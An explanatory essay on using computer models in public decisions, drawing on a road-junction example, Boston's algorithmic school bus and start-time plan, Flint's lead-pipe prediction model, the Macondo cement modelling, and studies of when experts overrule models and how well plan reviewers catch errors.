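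A rule requiring the team leader to be on site doesn't guarantee that they inspect the deck themselves. They can walk it with a tablet and accept every crack the software has marked, and an auditor who checks only attendance would find nothing wrong. The owner can reduce this risk by having the leader record defects before opening the software's crack map, though this would use up some of the two hours saved. A European owner has to look for an equivalent rule in national inspection law, because the AI Act doesn't contain one.

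## What else will the action change?

Suppose the gas company accepts a concrete slab, the owner sells the strip of garden, and the turning lane prevents the predicted 1.6 injury crashes a year. The lane could still do harm that the planning tool missed, because the tool counted only crashes at the junction. An easier turn may tempt drivers to use the side road as a shortcut, past a primary school 300 metres away. Pedestrians will also have to cross another 3.3 metres of road.

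Neither effect makes the 1.6 wrong, and neither would show up as a wider margin of error around it. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that this is true of any model. Whatever its specification leaves out doesn't appear in the results at all. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose, but the point is an old one in statistics.)

The tool's objective does not account for the children walking to school. Drivers start using the shortcut only once the lane makes turning easier. Problems can also arise when one program treats another's output as fact.

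*AI bus route fail* (2023) describes an objective that was too narrow. A company used AI to cut the school bus routes in Jefferson County, Kentucky, from 730 to 600, and one report called the result a "transportation disaster". If the stops stay the same, each remaining route has about 22% more of them on average, and some have far more. The software may have worked perfectly. The post argues that what to optimise typically matters more than the method. Even a sensible objective can leave open who benefits first, and residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about this when the city replaced its lead pipes.

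### Predicting crashes and predicting the effect of a lane

A model can predict crashes well and still be wrong about the effect of building a turning lane. Authorities tend to build these lanes where traffic is heavy and crashes are common. If junctions with a lane average 5.0 injury crashes a year and junctions without one average 3.6, a model fitted to these records will associate lanes with more crashes. This improves its predictions, because a lane is a sign of a dangerous junction. But if an engineer changes "no lane" to "lane" in the inputs to estimate the effect of building one, the predicted number of crashes will rise, even if every lane ever built has reduced crashes.

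Adding traffic volume to the model removes some of this distortion, but not the part caused by things nobody recorded, such as a bend that hides oncoming cars. A good record of predicting figures like the 4.2 is therefore poor evidence that the 2.9 is right. Testing the 2.9 requires a study of junctions where someone built a lane.

Comparing the same junction before and after a change can still mislead, because authorities often act after a bad year. Suppose a junction with no supermarket nearby has a long-run average of 4.2 injury crashes a year. If crashes happen independently, it will have eight or more in about 6% of years by chance. Among 600 such junctions, about 38 will have a year like that, and those are the ones that get attention. The next year they will average 4.2 again even if nobody changes them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

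| What the authority does | Crashes in the bad year | Average in the next year | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4.2 | 48% |
| Builds the lane | 8 | 2.9 | 64% |

The lane prevents 1.3 crashes a year, but a before-and-after report would credit it with 5.1, about four times as many.

In practice nobody knows the long-run average exactly. If 4.2 is only a prediction for junctions of this type, the eight crashes also suggest that this junction is worse than most. Road safety analysts can take a weighted average of the two figures. With equal weights, this gives (4.2 + 8) / 2 = 6.1. The crash count should get more weight when there are more years of records, or when junctions of the same type differ a lot.

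### Comparison sites and staged trials

Comparison sites that the authority chose in the same way give better evidence. Suppose twenty junctions have eight crashes each, and ten of them get lanes. The next year, the ten with lanes have 29 crashes in total and the other ten have 42. The earlier counts were partly bad luck in both groups, so both would have fallen even without the lanes. Dividing 29 by 42 therefore estimates the lane's effect, a factor of 0.69.

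The groups will still differ if engineers chose the sites where they expected the lanes to work best. An authority that can't afford 20 lanes in one year can avoid this with a staged trial, drawing lots for the ten to build first and using the other ten sites as the comparison until their lanes are built.

Ten sites in each group are too few to show whether the lanes reduce crashes. Allowing for chance, the true factor could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 1.11, so the lanes might be increasing crashes. With 30 sites in each group and the same crash rates, the range would narrow to about 0.53 to 0.91. The comparison sites also have to be far enough away not to receive diverted traffic. If drivers switch to an untreated comparison junction nearby, crashes there rise and the lane looks more effective than it is.

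### When one model's output feeds another

The planning tool uses the crash model's predictions to pick the most promising junctions. Even if the predictions are right on average, those for the chosen junctions will tend to be too high. If a lane would prevent exactly 1.0 crash a year at each of 100 junctions, and the predictions vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest prediction will typically be about 1.75. The tool will recommend that junction, and the authority will expect 75% more benefit than it will get.

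Each program would pass if tested separately. The problem is regression to the mean again, caused this time by chance errors in the predictions rather than chance variation in the crash counts. Before comparing benefits with costs, the authority should re-estimate the benefit at the chosen junctions from data that was not used to choose them.

One program's changes can also make another program's predictions wrong. A signal-timing tool might respond to the new lane by giving turning traffic more green time, which would make the shortcut past the school more attractive. The model that recommended the lane used the old timings, so someone has to run the programs together, with the lane included, and check the predicted traffic on the surrounding roads.

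Bertsimas and Delarue's *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* lists the linked decisions a school district must make: which school each pupil attends, how the pupil gets there and when school starts. In Boston, an algorithm was already assigning pupils to schools before anyone optimised the bus routes. Boston magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found* describes researchers' finding that pupils in less affluent areas remained at a disadvantage because good schools were unevenly spread across the city. A bus-routing program takes such assignments as given, so it can shorten pupils' journeys but can't give them places at better schools.

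The best bus trips for one school may leave buses in the wrong place for the next. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that a routing program performed 20% better when it worked out two sets of trips for each school and then chose between them based on the whole city's needs.

### Boston's buses and school hours

These researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a Boston Public Schools contest to improve bus routes. The district spent over 10% of its $1 billion budget on transport. Schools started at different times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so one bus could serve up to three schools each morning.

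The routing program assigned pupils to stops within a maximum walking distance, joined the stops into trips, and linked trips to different schools so that one bus could do several. It was designed to use as few buses as possible within limits on riding time, bus capacity and wheelchair access. Its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in 2017, to make the transition smoother. By the researchers' figures, this still saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

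Changing the hours was harder, because changing one school's hours affects the buses that serve others. A second program estimated how well the trips for each pair of schools would fit together at different start times. It re-optimised the start times for a small group of schools while holding the rest fixed, then repeated this with other groups until it found no further improvement. When the researchers considered only the number of buses, they found a schedule that needed 450.

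The district also wanted later starts for teenagers, whose health suffers when school begins early, and earlier finishes for young children, so they would get home before dark. It promised to give medically fragile pupils priority and to spread start times more fairly. In 1990, Boston had agreed to rotate the times among schools every five years, but it never did. By 2017, elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods started later.

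On 6 December 2017, the school committee unanimously approved the new policy, and the district published each school's hours the next day. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 105 of the 125 schools (84%) would have changed their hours. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%.

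Boston's computer-generated school schedule would have opened 17 schools at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). One elementary school's day would have ended at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10. The Henderson School, which teaches children with special medical needs alongside others, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there used a feeding tube and needed almost two hours to get out of the house.

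Many parents of high school pupils welcomed the plan. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that others started a petition that gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, and that more than 80 people signed up to complain at a committee meeting. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours.

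On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new hours for 2018–19. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had disrupted families more than the district intended. He promised a new schedule for later years and left the policy in place. The district also kept the bus-routing program. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes staff starting with its routes and adjusting them.

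Boston's buses still run late. The Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) describes one bus that arrived after the morning bell more than 150 times last school year. District officials partly blamed staff shortages, mechanical problems and bad weather. These delays are not evidence for or against the 2017 routes, because other things have changed in the nine years since.

### Was the model wrong, or the objective?

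The model was arguably wrong, because it counted the district's transport costs but apparently not what families would pay for childcare if school ended earlier. At one elementary school, after-school care cost $325 a month, or $3,250 for ten months. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman puts the savings that Boston gave up at as much as $15 million. If about 4,600 more children had needed care at $3,250 each, their families would have spent that full $15 million. One parent told WBUR that such costs could drive middle-class families out of the district, which would also have changed where the buses needed to go.

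The plan would have closed the racial gap in early elementary school starts, but more black and Latino children would have started early than before. Chang told parents that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. Chang and the committee acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's education, as WGBH reported. The plan looked better across all ages, with about 54% of each major racial group starting between 8 and 9 a.m.

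Others blame the officials' choice of objective. Joichi Ito and Kade Crockford criticised the changes in a newspaper article headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", according to MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) calls the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict". Bertsimas and colleagues found that parents disagreed even within a single school, and that satisfying them slightly better across the district would take many more buses.

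Officials could have chosen a plan that gave more weight to stability. Councillor Michelle Wu argued that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The researchers could have tried that as a constraint and shown how many more buses it would require and how many fewer high schools could start later. Goodman thinks a more stable plan might have won more support, though it would have been somewhat less equitable.

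The consultation didn't present families with this choice. It reached about 10,000 people but didn't explain well how their own schedules would change. According to the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, the district asked parents about later high school starts but not about earlier elementary ones. Survey response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, so the district heard less from many of the families least able to adapt.

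The political explanation accounts for more of what happened, since even a perfect model could not have avoided making some families' mornings worse. But the two explanations overlap, because leaving out childcare made the model incomplete and was also a decision about whose costs to count.

UVA Darden explains that two of the MIT researchers later used a simpler estimate of bus costs in San Francisco, so the program could produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. Officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet and saw which schedules remained possible. San Francisco changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

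A later survey found that most elementary school families and staff approved, but only mildly. *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster, reports average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, and 2.98 among African American families. San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law was about to require later starts, and the pandemic had already moved lessons online. The interactive tools may have helped, but we can't tell how much by comparing the two cities.

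### Checking for side effects at the junction

The road authority can begin by writing down who gains and who loses from the turning lane.

| Who is affected | What changes | Does the tool count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers at the junction | 1.6 fewer injury crashes a year, or 1.1 if the supermarket entrance weakens the effect | Yes |
| People crossing on foot | About three more seconds in the road | No |
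| The household next to the junction | Less garden, with traffic closer to the house | No |
| Children walking to school | More traffic on the side road | No |

The next step is to ask these people what they might lose. Parents could say whether they would accept 150 more vehicles in the half hour before school, and what would make that tolerable. If they were asked "Do you want a safer junction?", they would say yes, which would be as little help as the yes Boston got about teenagers' sleep. Someone should ask parents at the school gate as well as online, because the families who don't answer surveys may be the ones whose children walk.

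The authority also has to trace where the risk goes. Say that 300 vehicles pass the school in that half hour now, and a traffic model predicts 450 with the lane. A child needs about six seconds to cross. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second, the share of gaps longer than six seconds is

e^(−6q)

Traffic rises from 0.167 to 0.25 vehicles per second, so the share of usable gaps falls from 37% to 22%. Children will wait longer for a gap, and some will run.

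The number of extra crashes may be small. If this stretch has 0.2 injury crashes a year and they rise in line with the traffic, the lane adds 0.1 there while preventing 1.6 at the junction. The lane would easily pass if a tool compared only total crashes. But it shifts risk from drivers with seat belts to children on foot, so the authority should consider a pedestrian crossing, or closing the side road to through traffic at school times.

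Reversible steps are useful because the traffic model may be wrong. Before construction starts, the authority can give turning traffic a longer green light for four weeks and count vehicles outside the school. If there are too many, it can restore the old timings the same day. A low count would be weaker evidence, since some drivers take months to discover a shortcut. Boston was similarly cautious with its buses, removing 50 when the program's solution allowed 120, but then tried to change the hours of 105 schools at once. Changing the hours gradually would have been harder because the schools share buses.

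Finally, the authority should decide in advance what would make it reverse its decision, as it would with a trigger level on an excavation. It is unlikely to dig up a new lane, so the rule has to apply to something it can realistically withdraw. For example, it could ban the turn between 8 and 9 a.m. if more than 375 vehicles pass the school in that half hour, averaged over two weeks. The legal order for the ban should be ready before the lane opens.

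### When to stop looking

Someone can always think of another effect. The shortcut might delay an ambulance, or the supermarket might lose customers during the roadworks. If the authority has to trace every effect, it will never build anything, and each month of delay means about 0.13 injury crashes that the lane would have prevented. Consultation is slow, too. NSBA's *The research is clear, but changing high school start times is hard* describes how Seattle consulted people once on whether to change school hours and again on how to reduce the harm, in a process that took more than two years.

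Delay also favours people who are comfortable with things as they are. When Boston withdrew its plan, many teenagers still had to start school unhealthily early, while elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods kept their later start times.

If Fauriat is right, no analysis can prove that the list of effects is complete, so the authority has to choose where to stop. It could keep investigating only while an answer might change the decision and would be worth the delay. For example, it could count vehicles at the school, which takes a few mornings and could lead to a new crossing. It could skip a study of the supermarket's sales if no plausible result would stop the lane. People who match checking to risk would agree that severe or irreversible effects deserve more time.

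The people applying this rule may have the same blind spots as the people who set the objective. Boston's planners might sincerely have judged that childcare costs wouldn't change their decision. An outsider can help by raising what planners overlook, as when a Henderson parent asked WBUR whether anybody had considered that the school was full-inclusion. Showing the draft hours to one parent from each of the 17 schools due to open at least two hours earlier would have taken a few days.

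## When should an expert overrule the model?

In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a computer model that predicted which homes had lead water pipes. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that through 2017, when the model helped decide where to dig, crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them (about 70%). In 2018, under a new contractor, they checked 10,531 properties by mid-December, and only 1,567 (about 15%) needed new pipes.

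This case supports following the model less clearly than it seems to. The city had also changed its goal, and the rate would have fallen somewhat anyway because crews had already replaced many of the lead pipes.

### How the lead-pipe model worked

Flint began taking its drinking water from a river in April 2014 without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. The city then had to replace the lead pipes that connect homes to the water main, but didn't know where they were. Its records were over 100,000 handwritten index cards and some annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a quarter of the homes recorded as having copper pipes had another material in at least part of the line.

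Volunteer researchers combined these records with the age, value and location of each property, water tests, and state inspections of the pipes visible in basements. They trained a program on homes where crews had seen the buried pipe. For every other home, it estimated the probability that the pipe was lead or galvanised steel, which also had to be replaced. A second statistical step adjusted the estimates by neighbourhood, moving them closer to the city average where crews had dug few holes.

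The researchers updated the model as results came in, but these updates can skew its predictions if crews dig only where they expect lead. One early round found lead at 165 of 171 homes, nearly all in three neighbourhoods. The researchers therefore had crews check homes elsewhere with a hydrovac truck, which exposes a pipe through a small hole for as little as $250. They proposed favouring homes where the predictions were uncertain, since those results would improve the model most.

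Other sources put the success rate at about 80% because they leave out these inspections. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, the researcher Eric Schwartz counts only homes that crews visited intending to replace the pipe. Abernethy and colleagues put that rate at 81.2%. The 70% also covers homes that crews visited only to inspect the pipe, which makes it the fairer comparison with 2018. Abernethy and colleagues also acknowledge that their model had less influence on where crews replaced pipes than on where they inspected them, so the whole 70% can't be attributed to the model.

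### Why Flint set the model aside

The engineering firm AECOM took over under a $5 million contract signed on 28 December 2017, nearly three months after the previous team's contract ended. Schwartz emailed AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five times in early 2018 and got no answer. Wong told Route Fifty that AECOM had only a heat map of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a database with a score for every address.

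Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* describes a sworn statement in which Wong gave other reasons. He said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what old buried pipes were made of, and thought developing a model could cost up to $350,000. But the statement's appendix included a map based on the researchers' predictions.

The mayor, Karen Weaver, asked for digging across the whole city and at every house on the chosen blocks, partly for political reasons. Residents complained when a crew dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs, and city officials didn't want to tell a councillor why nobody was working in that councillor's ward. Wong doubted that residents would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

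In mid-2018, crews found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper because the small hydrovac holes had exposed only part of the line. Weaver ordered full excavations instead. That was a reasonable response to a bad inspection method, but crews could still have used the model's ranking to decide where to excavate first.

### How much of the fall came from dropping the model?

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that sued the city, reports in *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* that the work finished in June 2025, after checks at 28,000 homes and nearly 11,000 pipe replacements. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 19,200 homes, of which about 4,800, or roughly 25%, had lead or galvanised pipes.

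With a perfect model, the city could have found at most 4,800 bad pipes in 10,531 digs, a rate of 45%. Choosing addresses at random would have given a rate of about 25%, and the city's actual rate was 15%.

So 25 points of the 55-point fall were unavoidable for that number of digs, because crews had already replaced more than half of the bad pipes. Another 20 points are the difference between choosing sites with perfect knowledge and choosing them at random, and a real model would have recovered only some of them. The last ten points are how far the city fell below random choice. Losing a model doesn't by itself make results worse than chance, so they probably came from the decision to spread the work across the city and dig up whole blocks.

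Crews had not run out of likely streets either. From January to August 2018, they dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found bad pipes at 156. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found bad pipes at 46. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports 74 digs across the five voting precincts where the model predicted the most lead, and 1,565 across the five where crews dug most. In the second group, the model predicted about 300 bad pipes and crews found about 130. Its estimate was too high, but it was right that most digs there would not find any.

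Wong's estimate of the total number of replacements was closer than the researchers', although their model was better at identifying which addresses needed them. In 2016, the researchers estimated that the city needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements, depending partly on how many empty homes it counted. Wong saw no reason to expect more than 18,000, and the settlement work ended with nearly 11,000.

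### What happened when the model came back

In early 2019, Flint agreed in a court settlement to use the model again. The settlement required the city to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have bad pipes, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* (2019).

BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019), a post by the company that the model's developers founded, quotes a local news report that crews found bad pipes at 64% of the homes on the list and 3% of the other homes they dug up. Comparing these two groups is better evidence than comparing 2019 with 2018, because both groups come from the same year. Bad pipes were also easier to find in 2019, because so many of the 2018 digs were at homes with copper that the share of bad pipes among the unchecked homes had risen from 25% to about 37%. The list still did much better than a random draw from those homes.

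### What each lead pipe cost to find

Excavating a pipe costs about $3,000, and replacing it adds $2,000, according to Rockefeller Foundation's *The Race to Eliminate Lead-Contaminated Drinking Water*. If a share *r* of the digs find a bad pipe, the cost of each replacement is

3,000 / r + 2,000

| Share of digs that find a bad pipe | Digs for each one found | Excavation cost | Total with replacement |
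|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (through 2017) | 1.4 | $4,300 | $6,300 |
| 45% (the most possible in 2018) | 2.2 | $6,600 | $8,600 |
| 25% (random choice in 2018) | 4.0 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| 15% (actual result in 2018) | 6.7 | $20,200 | $22,200 |

The developers report similar figures, $6,085 with the model and $23,844 without it (Schwartz, Abernethy and colleagues, 2020, *Using AI to reduce uncertainty of lead service line replacement*). Both calculations somewhat overstate the 2018 cost if they use the price of a full excavation for the cheaper hydrovac holes.

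They also assume that digging up a copper pipe is a waste, but whether it is depends on the aim. The settlement eventually required the city to check all of the estimated 28,400 eligible homes. Digging at 28,000 homes and replacing 11,000 pipes costs about $106 million in any order, so a good order gets the lead out sooner but doesn't save money. At the end of 2018, about 3,200 homes still had bad pipes, and well-targeted digging could have reached most of them that year.

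Weaver's wish to check every home was therefore defensible, and Schwartz himself supported it. The mistake was letting that wish also decide the order of the digs. The city could have kept some digs for the wards with little lead, so that every councillor could point to a crew, and used the model for the rest. At the 2019 rates, 800 digs from the model's list and 200 elsewhere would have found bad pipes at about 518 homes, or 52% of those dug.

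### Macondo's cement

Flint could correct its mistake the next year, but the team at Macondo, a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, had one chance. In April 2010, it had to pump cement into the gap between the steel casing and the rock to keep oil and gas out of the well. If the casing leans against the rock, the cement may leave channels of drilling mud that gas can flow through. Rings called centralisers hold the casing in the middle of the hole.

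BP had six centralisers on the rig. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, an engineer at Halliburton, the cementing contractor, modelled the job on 15 April using new measurements of the hole. The model predicted significant channelling with ten centralisers and much less with 21. BP ordered 15 more, and one of its managers wrote that the team had to be consistent in "honoring the model".

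When the extra centralisers reached the rig the next day, they turned out to have separate collars. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, went back to using six centralisers because he thought the collars might slip and jam the casing on its way down, and because fitting the extra ones would take ten hours.

Guide had a good kind of reason for overruling the model, because the model didn't cover the risk of a jam. But his team weighed that risk only against the cost of repairing bad cement later. The Commission found no sign that BP's engineers or Halliburton had considered that poor centring might make a blowout more likely.

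On the evening of 18 April, Halliburton's engineer sent BP a new model run that rated the potential for gas flow as "SEVERE". By then the crew had been lowering the casing for more than 17 hours, so it was late to add centralisers. They pumped the cement on 19 April. The well blew out the next day, killing 11 people.

### Doubts about the warning

The warning came from a model with wrong inputs. A federal investigation published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, lists several.

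| Input | In the model | In the well |
|---|---|---|
| Number of centralisers | 7 | 6 |
| Centraliser diameter | 8.6 inches | 10.5 inches |
| Spacing | Every 45 feet | Uneven |
| Fluid pressure in the reservoir rock (pounds per gallon) | 13.97 | 12.5 to 12.6 |
| Temperature while pumping | 135°F | 140°F |

One fewer centraliser should make channelling worse, but the wider centralisers and lower fluid pressure would probably reduce the risk. Nobody could tell which effect was larger without running the model again. Halliburton's engineer had done three runs in the afternoon and evening of 15 April, but BP never asked for one with the actual centraliser positions, and Halliburton never did one.

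The investigators disagree slightly about how much the centralisers mattered. BSEE's panel found no evidence that using six instead of 21 caused the blowout. The Commission concluded only that using six raised the risk, rejecting both Halliburton's claim that this made the cement fail and BP's claim that it probably didn't. A severe rating for gas flow potential didn't make failure certain. Halliburton had given that rating on 53 other jobs since 2005, and BSEE notes that crews had completed such jobs successfully.

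The team at Macondo went ahead without finding out whether the model was right, though the case doesn't prove that it was. BP staff testified that they had looked only at the pressure charts and hadn't reviewed the gas flow figures, so apparently nobody at BP had judged the model's warning to be wrong.

BP also passed up a way to check the result, though going against a warning is a good reason to check more carefully. Technicians were waiting on the rig to test the cement with instruments, which would have cost about $128,000 and taken eight hours of rig time. BP sent them home on the morning of 20 April because the pumping had seemed to go well. If rig time cost $1 million a day, the test would have cost about $460,000 in total. If it could reliably have revealed bad cement, and missing bad cement would cost even $10 million, the test was worth running if the chance of bad cement was above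 4.6%.

### How often overrides help

Flint and Macondo are memorable because they went badly, so they can't show how often experts are right to overrule a model. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could change the software's predictions. At three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was also less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests staff were too optimistic.

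This is probably because a planner who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as a sales promotion that the software doesn't cover. A planner may make a small change just to feel useful. An engineer who raises a junction's prediction from 4.2 injury crashes a year to 4.4 but can't say why is probably adding noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a similar pattern among American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have.

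*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate. The models in those experiments are long out of date, but the pattern matters more as models improve, because an expert who sees only what the model sees will more often be the less accurate of the two.

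Newer results are mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists did better overall with AI but sometimes gave up correct estimates. None of these studies involved an engineer just back from the site, who may well have information that the model lacks.

### Information the model lacks

A little statistics shows why that knowledge matters more than general skill. Suppose the model predicts 4.2 injury crashes a year at a junction and an engineer expects 6.2. The model's errors have a standard deviation of *m* = 1 and the engineer's of *e* = 2, so the engineer is much less accurate. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight to give the engineer's estimate is

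(m² − rme) / (m² + e² − 2rme)

If the errors are unrelated, the engineer's estimate gets a weight of 1/5 and the best estimate is 4.6, so the engineer improves the prediction despite being the worse forecaster. But if the engineer and the model both rely partly on the same traffic count and *r* is 0.5, the weight falls to zero and the authority should keep the model's prediction of 4.2.

Nobody will know *r* exactly, so a practical substitute is to ask the engineer what they know that isn't in the model. "A supermarket opened an entrance 40 metres away" is a good answer, while "it feels high" suggests that the engineer is reworking the facts the model already used, but less accurately.

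A later dispute in Flint shows how this test works. The city refused to dig in two neighbourhoods with 180 homes because the homes dated from the 1990s or later. The model already used the age of each home and still predicted bad pipes at 48 of them. The city's extra evidence was weak because its files showed what contractors had planned to install, not what they had installed, and left out whole streets.

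Digging crews had found bad pipes at three of eight homes in these neighbourhoods, but at only two of 100 homes elsewhere that records dated to 2000 or later. The judge ordered the city to dig, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) that the likelihood of finding lead affected only the priority of the work, not the duty to do it. The homes' age was a fair reason to dig there last.

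If the expert has information that an input is wrong, it's better to correct it and rerun the model than to guess at a new answer. This step was missing at Macondo. If the expert wants a different aim, as Weaver did, they should state it and ask what trade-offs it would involve. The expert can do either without arguing that the model predicts badly.

### Keeping score

Almost everyone who overrules a model thinks they have a good reason, so a firm needs a record that it can check later. The road authority's entry for the turning lane might look like this:

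| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model output | Build the lane, which will prevent 1.6 injury crashes a year |
| Override | Postpone the lane |
| What the model lacks | The supermarket entrance, 40 metres from the junction |
| Engineer's prediction | The lane will prevent only 1.1 crashes a year |
| How and when to score it | Compare crash records at similar junctions with an entrance, June 2027 |

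The engineer should write the prediction down before anyone knows the result, because it's easy to remember having been right.

Scoring an override is hard because the authority sees only the result of what it did. If it never builds the lane, it will never know how many crashes the lane would have prevented there, so the entry relies on other junctions. The comparison is direct in a programme like Flint's, where crews eventually dig at every home. For example, if an engineer replaces 40 addresses on the model's list with 40 others, crews might later find bad pipes at 26 of the engineer's choices (65%) and 20 of the addresses removed (50%).

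That is a 15-point advantage, but with so few homes the true difference could be from 6 points worse to 36 points better. If the same rates held for 400 swaps, the range would narrow to between 8 and 22 points better, and the firm could trust the engineer's judgement on such homes. Where crews won't reach every site and mistakes do little harm, the firm can toss a coin to decide whether to follow the engineer or the model at some of the disputed ones.

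The firm should also score overrides separately by the type of reason given. If overrides for "new entrance nearby" keep improving predictions, someone should add entrances to the model. If overrides for "resident complained" don't, the firm may still want to respond to complaints, but it should count that as a service to residents.

### When to follow the model by default

If people have to explain every override but can accept the model's answer with one click, a log can make them more likely to accept it, which automation bias already inclines them to do. The authority should therefore also ask for written reasons for a random sample of acceptances, and nobody should get a poor appraisal just for overriding often. If an engineer hasn't overruled a tool once in 400 recommendations, the tool may be excellent, but a manager should check whether the engineer is still making the decisions.

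Following the model by default makes most sense when it has a measured record on similar cases, results come back quickly, and mistakes are easy to correct. Choosing the next street to dig in Flint met all these conditions. The engineer can still depart from the list, but must first name the information the model lacks. It also helps if the contractor has a reason to care about the result. Flint paid its contractors even when they dug and found only copper. Schwartz and colleagues advise cities to hire separate firms for inspection and replacement, and to judge the replacement firm partly on how many of its digs find lead.

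A city can use the model by default without following every prediction. In a March 2025 leaflet, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes prediction as a complement to other ways of finding lead pipes. A city might excavate where lead is likely and inspect pipes visually where it isn't, which could also catch mistakes in places the model rates as safe.

The default should be weaker where failures are rare and severe, because an engineer's whole career may not produce enough logged results to show who was right. In such cases, a hunch may be reason enough to override the model and add an inspection, since this risks only a few hours' work. But an engineer who wants to go ahead despite a warning should first correct the inputs, rerun the model and arrange a test of the result.

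## What do checklists, second checkers and signatures catch?

An engineer's decision to follow or overrule the model usually goes through a formal review before anyone acts on it. A colleague checks the work, somebody completes a checklist, and the responsible person signs. CROSS's safety reports describe errors that got past all of these checks. The reports can't show what share of errors the reviewers stopped, because an error that a reviewer catches in time may never be reported.

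Radiotherapy clinics have measured that share. A radiotherapy plan sets the beam angles and the dose each part of the body receives. Software increasingly drafts the plan from a scan of the patient, and a medical physicist reviews it before treatment starts, much as an engineer reviews a finished design before signing it.

### How many errors plan review catches

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of near misses at one institution. They found that physicists caught 47 (38%) of the 125 potentially severe errors that reached their review and that the review could have detected. The true rate may be higher, since a physicist who fixes an error on the spot may not log it.

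Planting known errors lets researchers measure what share of them reviewers catch. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts and caught 67% of the errors. For *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty plans into the weekly meetings where doctors review one another's cases, and the doctors caught 55% of those plans.

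These averages combine very different detection rates for different kinds of error. In the 2018 experiment, the physicists caught 92% of the doses that differed from the prescription, which they could find by comparing two numbers. None of them noticed that one plan was based on the wrong scan, although so few reviewed that chart that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. A plan based on the wrong scan is internally consistent, as is a turning lane designed from an old survey.

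Reviewers also struggle to notice missing data. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one of the planted errors was a scan with missing slices, and none of the physicists who reviewed it noticed the gap. One of the five radiation therapists asked to approve scans in the same experiment pointed out every error aloud, but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

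### A wrong number in an automated plan

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that plans prostate treatment automatically once a user enters a few settings. One setting is the margin, a band around the target that also receives the full dose in case the patient moves. The standard margin was 4 millimetres behind the prostate and 6 millimetres elsewhere, but the researchers entered 3 millimetres all round in four of 20 plans.

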